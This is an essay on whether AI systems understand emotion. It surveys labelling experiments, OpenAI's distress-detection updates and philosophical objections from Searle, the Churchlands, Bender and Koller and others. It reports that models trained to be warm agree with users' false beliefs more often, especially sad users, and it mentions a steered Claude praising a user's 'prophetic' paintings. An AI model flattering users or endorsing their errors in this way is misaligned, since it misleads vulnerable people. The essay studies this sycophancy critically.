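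Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these experiments with a newer model and 272 participants. Participants described a recent experience and waited a minute for a reply from AI or, supposedly, another participant. The label changed ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Labeling the reply as AI clearly lowered ratings of how much the responder cared about the participant and shared their feelings. Ratings of how well the responder understood the participant fell less, and that drop was not statistically significant.

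That difference makes sense because readers can judge from the text whether a reply shows an understanding of what happened, but whether anyone cared depends on who sent it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people use human empathy to judge how close a relationship is and what commitment to expect, and that empathy becomes less informative once it takes little effort or is automated. Even partial automation may make it less informative. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no more empathic than advice labelled as the work of AI alone.

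### Choosing the reply that rates lower

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then picked from a deck of cards marked "human" or one marked "AI", and received a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives instead.

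| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and highly rated amateurs | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues found that people more often chose a human but rated the AI replies higher, a pattern they call the "AI empathy choice paradox." The preference for humans was mild. AI still got around 40% of the choices, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose it most of the time. Participants also chose before seeing a reply. They may have wanted a person for reasons unrelated to the quality of the writing, which would make the pattern less paradoxical than its name suggests.

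The last column matters just as much for judging AI's emotional ability, because AI's apparent lead over people depends heavily on who the people are. The lead was 0.83 points over ordinary student writers but only 0.18 over carefully selected ones. All of these writers were also strangers to the participants. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that someone might accept a less accomplished reply from a best friend because the friend knows them.

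One common explanation for the penalty on AI replies, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, is that people value empathy for the effort it takes. Participants in all four studies gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if a person had written the text, or a full and careful reply may look like hard work. Either way, a well-liked template could also give the appearance of effort.

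### What a rating can't separate

A rating records how a reply feels to the person who reads it, which is worth measuring because feeling heard is a large part of what people want when they confide in someone. But the labelling experiments show that ratings can change while the text and the processing that produced it stay the same. Two very different processes can also produce equally popular replies. The generic condolence in the table of invented replies might score nearly as well as the specific one, since most bereaved people would find nothing wrong with it.

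Averages make this worse, because a standard reply that suits nine people in ten will get an excellent average rating even if it fails the tenth. The tenth person's reply is the one that helps distinguish sensitivity from a template, since a sensitive system would have replied to that person differently. People may also rate some bad replies highly. The user with the prophetic paintings, for example, might well have preferred the reply Claude wrote when researchers steered it towards "loving", which called the paintings a gift.

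Researchers could learn more by giving each participant either the reply a model wrote to their message or one it wrote to somebody else with a similar problem, after removing details that would expose the switch. If the swapped replies were rated almost as highly, people were mostly responding to the template. Much lower ratings would show that the original replies contained something specific to the person, although that might be no more than a good paraphrase of their message. Wenger and colleagues come close to measuring the value of a tailored reply. Participants in their fourth study received replies to their own stories, but nobody received a reply intended for someone else.

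### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

Questions with factual answers avoid some of these problems, because a pleasant reply can still be shown to be wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

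The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four sets of questions, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers then gave each question an extra sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much was at stake.

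| Added to the question | Extra errors in the warm version |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Anger or happiness | Not significantly different from adding nothing |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |

The warm models also agreed with users' mistakes more often. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees that it is flat.

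Most of the obvious alternative explanations fail. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. Their replies were shorter, but length explained little of the difference in error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations, and their error rates stayed about the same or fell. Some errors could still have come from bad rewrites, since the researchers checked a random sample of only 50 messages. But it seems more likely that the models had learned from human writing that warm people avoid contradicting others, so training them to be warm also made them avoid it.

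These results are evidence of both uniform softening and tracking. Warm models had error rates 7.43 points higher even when the question contained no emotion, which is uniform softening. Sadness added about another 4.5 points while anger added no reliable increase, so the models were also tracking the particular emotion.

Still, this was a poor kind of sensitivity. The added sentences stated the mood fairly openly, so a keyword detector could have recognised it. More importantly, the models let the person's mood affect whether they corrected a mistake. A system with a good model of the person's situation would still correct the mistake but change how it did so. Someone who is sad, for example, may need a gentler explanation of why the Earth isn't flat.

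Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that their figures transfer directly to commercial chatbots. Companies may train their models in more sophisticated ways, and few people may say they are sad while asking a geography question. But the training conversations were not especially emotional, and the researchers found early signs of the same problem in personal advice. They also found that simply instructing a model to be warm could cause similar errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

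### Detecting distress in real conversations

Developers of deployed chatbots need to notice the few people in danger without treating everyone else as fragile. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company retrained GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

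Messages that show signs of distress are hard to detect accurately because they are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, 500 would show real signs of distress. The detector would catch 495 of these but also flag 9,995 harmless messages, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. OpenAI makes the same general point and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Its estimates of how common distress is also rely on this imperfect detection.

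The company reported large improvements on its own tests.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

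An automated grader produced the two middle columns, using OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. The clinicians saw smaller gains, although they compared the update with a different model. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The test conversations were deliberately difficult, and all concerned people who might be at risk. High scores show that the model replies appropriately when someone is in trouble, but a model that had learned to treat every user as if they were in crisis could score very well. To show that the model tracks how people feel, OpenAI would also have to show that it behaves normally when nothing is wrong.

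One of OpenAI's sample replies avoids the mistake the warm models made. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks which part is most frightening. Much of the reply would fit the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe, but the information it gives contradicts the user's belief. OpenAI chose the example to illustrate the update, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted than of how often the model replies this way.

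OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns requests that look harmless unless you know what the user said earlier. For instance, a question about how many tablets come in a packet means something different after the user has mentioned not wanting to wake up. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect such signals within a conversation. For signals spread across several conversations, a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious concern arises.

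In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of safe replies rose by 50%. Across separate conversations, it rose by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. But a reply that depends on what someone said earlier is better evidence of tracking how they feel than a high score on isolated messages. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which is evidence against the summaries making ChatGPT more cautious with everybody.

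Some of this tracking happens outside the model that talks to the user. A different model writes the safety summaries, and OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. As with the old Woebot, experts helped decide in advance what a good response includes, but here a language model composes the reply. The product as a whole may therefore respond to a user's state even if the chat model does little to detect it.

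Everyday chats are also an easy comparison because few of them resemble a crisis. A stricter test would include a nurse asking about overdoses, a novelist writing a suicide note for a character, and someone who says they are "dying" of embarrassment. It would pair each with a similarly worded conversation from a person who is in danger. OpenAI has published no results for such pairs, which would show most clearly whether ChatGPT responds to the person's state or becomes cautious whenever certain subjects come up.

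## The objection that processing text is not understanding

Even if ChatGPT recognised everyone in danger in those paired conversations and answered the nurse and the novelist normally, some philosophers and linguists would still deny that it understood any of them. They argue that a language model only processes text, and that doing this well isn't the same as understanding what somebody is going through.

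### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discusses programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. In another, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate it, but the programs could answer that question because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

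Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. Following the rules, he identifies the symbols that come in only by their shapes and hands out others in response. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he has no idea that a story is about a hamburger or that the man in it is angry.

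Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They manipulate symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, so thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough by itself to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

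Searle's Chinese room argument supports the third step. He named ELIZA among his targets, but the argument also applies to a language model if we replace the rulebook with a list of weights. The message about the two plates comes in as numbers. Searle does the arithmetic by hand and returns the numbers for "I'm so sorry" without ever learning that anyone has died. At one multiplication a second, he would need about 250 years per token for a model with 8 billion weights, but he considered speed irrelevant.

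Searle denied only that running the right program could be enough to make a machine think. He thought that brains are machines and that people might one day build other machines that think. His argument also applies to understanding in general, not just to emotion. He noted that a programmer can easily make a computer print "I love you, Suzy", but he thought the computer was no closer to understanding arithmetic than to feeling love. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that chatbots understand plumbing but not grief.

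The most common reply, the systems reply, is that the person in the room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because a process he carries out could amount to understanding Chinese even if he doesn't understand it himself. If asked in Chinese why the man stormed out, he would answer correctly, but if asked in English what he had just said, he would have no idea. Searle thought this showed that the Chinese part of him understood nothing, but a defender of the systems reply would expect the same result, because the two parts don't share information. Searle was right, though, that good answers alone are no reason to credit the system with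 understanding, and Block's lookup table supports this point. The systems reply shows that the system could understand, but evidence that it does would have to come from its internal workings.

### The luminous room and the Chinese gym

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), they agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought the third step of his argument assumed what he needed to prove. In their parody of the argument, a critic waves a magnet around in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that James Clerk Maxwell was wrong to propose, in 1864, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Waving the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for anyone to see, by a factor of about 10^15, so the critic has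 learned only about the limits of human eyesight. Similarly, Searle may have shown only what people find easy to imagine.

Searle rejected the comparison. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, whereas symbols as such only trigger the program's next step, and they could stand for anything. The man in the room might read them as chess moves, while somebody at the window reads them as stock market predictions.

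Researchers choose to call a pattern of activations in a language model "grief", so it is fair to ask whether another label would work equally well. Not every label would, because it has to fit the messages that produce the pattern and the way the reply changes when researchers alter the pattern. Anyone who interprets Claude's "terrified" vector as a chess move would have to explain why it becomes more active when the dose of Tylenol in a message rises. Such evidence rules out most alternative interpretations, but it could never rule out one with exactly the same structure.

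The second part of the Churchlands' reply is that brains work by transforming patterns of activity across vast numbers of connections, and that following rules about symbols is at most one of the skills they learn. They argued that the Chinese room argument would not apply to artificial neural networks that work in this way, even if it succeeded against ordinary programs.

Searle responded by imagining a "Chinese gym," a hall full of people who speak only English and who each do the job of one unit in a network. Together they produce correct Chinese answers, but none of them understands Chinese. He added that a single machine working one step at a time can perform any computation a parallel network can, so spreading the work out can't create understanding.

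Searle is right about parallel computation, and his point applies to language models because they run on digital hardware. A distributed representation of grief doesn't exempt a model from his argument. But the gym is no better than the room at showing that the whole system lacks understanding. As Churchland and Churchland pointed out, no single neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. Similarly, a bereavement counsellor can recognise that the person with the two plates is lonely, although no single neuron in the counsellor's brain can, so the inability of anyone in the gym to recognise it doesn't show that the whole system can't.

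They also calculated that a gym on the scale of a human brain would need 10^14 people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths, so intuitions about one hall are a poor guide. They expected that a faithful copy of a brain built this way would think, but conceded that there was no guarantee. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland likewise argues that Searle's extension of the argument to neural networks is fallacious. But a language model isn't a copy of a brain, so even someone who accepts these replies has no particular reason yet to think that it understands.

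### What "grief" would have to be connected to

Searle's argument is about running a program, while *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is about what a program can learn. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the speaker's intention, and understanding means recovering i from e. In the message about the plates, e is the two sentences, and i might be a wish for company or for reassurance that the habit is normal.

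1. Meaning connects the forms of language, such as marks on a page, to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. Forms alone don't provide enough information to learn the connection.
4. Therefore, a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

They illustrate this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the underwater cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two. It manages small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult, the octopus sends back "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. The islander finds the reply meaningful, but the meaning comes from the islander, much as it came from ELIZA's users. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon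 from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

Emotional support can resemble either the small talk or the bear attack. Bender and Koller think the octopus manages small talk because such talk is mainly social and the replies needn't depend on anything specific in the world. Many condolences are like this, since "I'm so sorry" would do for almost any loss. But suppose the islander writes, "I've stopped lighting the signal fire." To recognise despair, the octopus would have to work out that the fire was meant to attract a ship and that the islander no longer expects one.

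The octopus might manage that if earlier messages had discussed fires, ships and rescue. "Grief" may be easier to learn from text than "coconut". Knowing what a coconut is includes being able to pick one out from a row of objects, but people recognise grief largely from how someone's circumstances, beliefs and actions fit together, which novels and letters describe at length.

However, those descriptions are more words. "Funeral" and "plate" also need a connection to something outside language, and so does every word used to explain them. Children get these connections from other people. Bender and Koller cite experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen. A child probably learns "sad" in a similar way, when a parent says it about someone who is crying. Whether "grief" must also connect to a feeling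 of one's own is a separate dispute about embodiment.

The argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict text, which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. They accept that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, could supply part of the missing connection, and they mention signs of emotional stress as one such signal. Many current assistants have learned from images and sound, and post-training adds people's judgements of replies. Those judgements connect the assistants to what people want, but only weakly, since the raters are seldom the people who needed help.

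Bender and Koller's argument still covers base models trained only on text, and Keeman's probes found emotional information in these models. The finding doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller accept that networks learn a partial reflection of meaning, such as which words are similar. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors show how much emotional information such a reflection can contain.

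Their prediction that the octopus will eventually fail is easier to test. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. In 2019 they sent the plea about the bear to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A present-day assistant would offer usable advice. Its training data probably includes accounts of bear attacks and may include more than text, so this isn't a clean test of the argument. But a network without grounded meaning doesn't have to memorise whole replies, because it can learn structure that applies to new cases.

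### Internal structure as evidence of understanding

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz develop this reply in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and look for such connections inside networks.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules. In Othello, one move can flip many discs to the other colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. The model still produced legal moves, even when the researchers kept a quarter of the possible games out of its training and tested it on those. Using linear probes, researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations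 almost perfectly. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

A network trained on text-like data can therefore learn and use the structure of something it has never perceived. This weakens the claim that a model trained on form can only learn which forms go together. But the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas two sentences about plates don't determine what their writer feels. Beckmann and Queloz also warn against generalising too far from a game with 64 squares and no hidden information.

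They distinguish three kinds of understanding, and findings about emotion bear on each.

| Kind of understanding | What it would involve for emotion | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: one representation unites different descriptions of a thing | The same representation of grief, whether a text names it or implies it | Probes trained on named emotions also work on keyword-free stories, though shared vocabulary may explain part of this |
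| State of the world: the model represents particular facts and updates them | A record of who feels what, which changes with the facts | Claude's activations link named emotions to the right people |
| Principled: a general rule replaces memorised cases | A rule for deriving an emotion from a situation | Changing who was responsible moved a small Llama model's answers between anger and guilt, though the change may have acted on anger directly |

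For a representation to count as conceptual understanding, they want evidence that it responds to the concept in many forms, responds strongly only to that concept, and affects what the model does. Claude's "loving" vector does affect what the model does, but it probably doesn't represent the user's affection, because it becomes active whatever the user feels.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" in which memorised answers, shallow shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms all run at once, and they don't conclude that models understand in general. In logic problems, for example, researchers found a mechanism that processes the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound can override it. Something similar may happen with emotion. A model might represent a user's fear accurately and still produce a standard reassuring reply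 because a general tendency towards warmth is stronger.

Searle would not be persuaded, since he could do Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand without knowing that it concerned a game. The reply works only if understanding consists of grasping connections, and he thinks it requires more.

### The sympathetic character

Another objection accepts that a model's replies may be sophisticated but denies that the sympathy in them is the model's own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a system that plays a character. A hidden introduction describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. Applied to sympathy, the argument runs as follows:

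1. A chatbot's replies are what its assigned character would say.
2. The beliefs and feelings those replies express belong to the character, not to the model.
3. Therefore, the model is not itself sensitive to anyone.

Shanahan and colleagues support the first two steps with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object usually hasn't chosen one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name different objects, each consistent with everything it said earlier. If a chatbot says it has been worrying about a user since yesterday, it may be inventing the worry in the same way. They also argue that it is "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the character, so a kind reply doesn't conceal a cold or scheming model.

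The third step doesn't follow, and Shanahan and colleagues don't take it. They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, and improvisers have to respond to what their partners do. A performer can play a grieving widow without grieving, but can't reply aptly in that role without working out what the other performer's line meant. Likewise, a model playing a caring friend has to work out what such a friend would notice in the message. If it does that reliably, it has some cognitive empathy, even if every expression of sorrow is part of the act.

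Shanahan and colleagues also point out that playing a role can have real consequences. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending money, that person has lost the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, and thought further training might blur the distinction between the model and its characters.

Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this picture. They compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's novel, but reply that representations of emotion help determine what the character does. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that are produced by internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

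The steering experiment on Claude's preferences supports this. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303 points. Across 35 emotion vectors, the more closely a vector's activation had tracked Claude's preferences, the more steering with it changed them (a correlation of 0.85).

Users deal with the character, so "it's only a character" is a poor reason to ignore the assistant's functional emotions. However, having these emotions doesn't establish that the assistant is sensitive to users, because a character can act on strong emotions and still misjudge other people. The separate vectors for the other speaker's emotions are more relevant here, but the evidence that they influence how Claude helps people is still limited.

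### Objections that evidence can answer

People often mix these arguments with simpler claims about how a model works. Someone may cite the Chinese room and then add that chatbots only react to words such as "sad". The second claim is about a mechanism, and researchers can test it.

| Objection | Findings that bear on it | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| It only spots emotion words | Models distinguish stories without such words, respond to a changed dose, and largely discount an emotion that the text denies | Word-based classifiers trained on the same keyword-free stories |
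| It only retrieves memorised answers | Models scored about 80% both on tests with public question lists and on tests without them | Altered questions that make the memorised answer wrong |
| It has the information but doesn't use it | Changing activations changes emotion labels, preferences and replies | Changing only the model's estimate of the user's feelings |
| It gives everyone the same sympathy | Many replies share an order of tactics, and "loving" becomes active whatever the user feels, but other vectors vary with the message | Swapping replies between people with similar problems |

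The first objection is wrong if it refers only to words that name emotions. A subtler version, that models respond to the vocabulary of bad events, explains some of the probe results but not the effect of the dose. The objection about uniform sympathy is the strongest of the four because some evidence supports it. The answers may also differ between messages if Beckmann and Queloz are right that several mechanisms run in parallel.

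No experiment on a language model could answer Searle in this way. He grants that the answers may be perfect, and his argument covers any program, however its internal representations are organised. Searle regarded the third step of his argument as a logical truth. Churchland and Churchland thought science could eventually discover what produces meaning, but that would require a theory of how brains produce it, and more probes of Claude would not provide one.

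Evidence could disprove part of Bender and Koller's argument, their prediction that a system trained on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But they also say that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as programs trained on translations, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By the same reasoning, if a model trained only on text always recognised grief correctly, this would show that recognising grief doesn't require understanding. The two sides would then agree about what the model can do and disagree only about whether to call it understanding.

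## The objection that emotional understanding needs feeling, a body or something at stake

Searle's argument applies to understanding of any subject. Other critics think emotion is a special case, because a system could learn everything people have written about grief without ever having felt it, cared about anyone or had anything to lose. They disagree about which of these three things matters, and most of them concede more about AI's abilities than their conclusions suggest.

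### Empathy by definition

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, writing in The Conversation, gives three criteria for genuine empathy.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence of feelings | Feeling what it is like to have the other person's emotion in that situation | Working out the emotion by reasoning alone |
| Asymmetry | Having the emotion only because the other person has it, when it suits their situation better than one's own | Two parents' shared joy at their child's progress |
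| Other-awareness | Some awareness that the feeling is about another person's | Children who cry because another child is crying |

Misselhorn argues that AI systems don't know what it is like to feel anything, so they fail the first criterion and there is no need to consider the other two. She accepts that they can recognise emotions from faces, voices, physiological patterns or the meaning of words. She compares these systems to the popular idea of a psychopath, who reads other people's emotions to manipulate them, except that designers set an AI system's purposes.

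Anyone who accepts this definition and believes that language models feel nothing has to conclude that no model empathises with the writer who still sets two plates, however good its reply. But that conclusion depends largely on the definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) notes that people in health care usually define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI systems could plausibly do. The conclusion also depends on the substantial claim that no AI feels anything, which Misselhorn states without argument.

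The definition only denies that reasoning about emotions counts as empathy, so it doesn't beg the question about emotional intelligence. Using it to infer that a model can't recognise grief would. Misselhorn's main practical objection is moral. She thinks that giving a lonely or ill person a machine to talk to treats that person as an object, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody is really listening. This objection would still apply if the machine got a perfect score on every test of emotional intelligence.

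### Attention and the motive to help

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They focus on medicine, where empathy has measurable benefits. Patients often hint at a concern, for example by anxiously mentioning that a headache keeps coming back, and say more only if the doctor seems to grasp why it matters. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends a good deal on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried by worrying news. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them coped better after the diagnosis.

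One might expect the argument to be that AI has no inner experience. Montemayor and colleagues explicitly avoid relying on this, and hold that the person who gives empathy doesn't need any particular conscious sensation. Their argument is about attention:

1. Empathic care requires picking out what matters to this patient from a mass of information that doesn't.
2. To do this other than by accident, an agent needs a motive to help that guides its attention.
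3. AI systems have no such motives.
4. Therefore, an AI system can "care" for someone only by accident.

They think this would hold even for a conscious machine that wasn't made of living material. A machine could therefore meet Misselhorn's first criterion and still fail theirs.

The second step is the weak one. A smoke alarm has no motives, but it is no accident that it sounds when there is smoke. It is also no accident that Claude's "afraid" vector becomes more active as the Tylenol dose in a message rises. Montemayor and colleagues could reply that the alarm's reliability is its designers' achievement, much as Block said of his lookup table. But that reply is about who deserves credit for the help, and it leaves open whether the help will suit the patient. They also wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their description of AI as applying rules about a hypothetical patient to data about a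 real one fits language models poorly.

The benefits that Montemayor and colleagues list all depend on the patient *sensing* that the doctor empathises, so a patient who wrongly believed that a machine was worried might benefit too. They see this problem, and the "immoral" part of their conclusion responds to it. They object to comforting people with dementia by deceiving them, and to calling software empathic even when users know what it is, because hospitals short of money might then stop providing human empathy. How much this matters depends on how the AI is used. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant from mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health.

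Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI may be quite good at cognitive empathy. But they also argue that resonating with a patient's emotions makes a doctor better at imagining the patient's situation, because it draws the doctor's imagination to details that matter to that particular patient. If so, a system that can't resonate with people's emotions should be worse at reading individuals.

The two studies that compared models with human onlookers on first-person material don't show such a disadvantage. But those onlookers were strangers looking at finished material. A doctor who follows a patient's changes of mood for an hour and can ask questions has far more chance to benefit from resonance, and neither study tested anything like that.

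### Empathy that costs something

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggests two reasons why people like a sympathetic reply until they learn that AI wrote it. First, people who know that AI produced the words can't feel that anyone shares their pain or joy. Second, human empathy takes time and emotional effort, so choosing to offer it shows that the other person matters, whereas AI offers it to everyone without that effort.

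To illustrate the second reason, suppose half your acquaintances care about you. After a bereavement, 80% of those who care send a long, thoughtful letter, as do 10% of those who don't. A letter then raises the probability that its sender cares from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If AI makes such letters effortless and 90% of both groups send one, the probability stays at 50%. A letter is then no longer evidence that its sender cares, even if it is as perceptive as before.

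*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort storytellers and responders made. The more human effort people perceived, the more empathy, trust and support they perceived. In earlier experiments, Rubin, Perry and others changed only the label on a reply. People's preference for a human source was strongest when the reply emphasised shared feeling and care, according to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), an article from BFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University. Participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply.

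All this is good evidence about what people want from empathy, but not that AI misreads them, since the labelling experiments used identical text. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, add that recipients' attitudes also can't establish whether empathy is genuine. For example, a parent's empathy has value even if the child doesn't believe in it.

Tagesson and Stenseke also argue that attitudes to AI can change. They cite an experiment in which participants who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic. But the experimenters changed only what participants believed about the AI, so the result shows how easily someone could mislead users. Tagesson and Stenseke also suggest a personalised AI that treats its own user as more important than anyone else. That might feel more like being chosen, but the company could sell an equally devoted AI to every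 other customer.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI's expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can be empathic. It points out that the effort Perry values in human empathy also limits it. People get tired of empathising and tend to avoid doing it for strangers. They favour their own ethnic, racial or religious group, and may treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments, they saw none of these failings.

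Those trials were informal, and a model can be equally polite to everyone while reading some groups less accurately, as Llama did when it adopted different personas. Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that people who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' limited sympathy disappointing, and that an AI that sympathises unconditionally may encourage someone who is treating others badly. They leave open whether Perry is right that people feel most cared for when somebody has willingly made an effort. Their case for AI gives a reason to care about the effects of its replies, but it doesn't refute what Misselhorn or Montemayor and colleagues say AI lacks.

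### People who read feelings they don't share

Misselhorn mentions psychopathy as a warning about what AI might become, as do Montemayor and colleagues. But psychopathy also supports the view that emotional understanding doesn't need feeling, since Montemayor and colleagues describe psychopathic patients as very good at recognising feelings they don't share.

These patients have emotions, so someone could still hold that a system has to have felt *something* to understand what anyone feels. No human case could refute this, because everybody has felt something. A language model might be the first counterexample, if these critics are right that it feels nothing. They would then have to accept that it has cognitive empathy to the extent that it reads people correctly, or take Searle's position that it lacks something that never shows in its performance.

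### The argument from the living body

Another group of arguments begins with what emotions do for a body. An organism must keep its temperature, energy supply and much else within certain limits or it dies. Many researchers think emotions are part of this self-regulation, called homeostasis. Fear, for example, readies an animal to escape before it gets hurt. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reports that in 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies that regulate themselves, which would have states that matter to them in a way that goals set by a programmer do not.

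O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026), in *Processed Empathy*, apply similar reasoning to companion chatbots. They use the term autopoiesis for a living system's continual struggle to stay alive. They argue that people care about one another because they know how fragile life is, and that something that can't die can't care in the sense that therapy requires. They borrow an analogy from Bekkers and Ciaunica: a computer can simulate a rainstorm perfectly without getting wet. Searle had used the same comparison in 1980.

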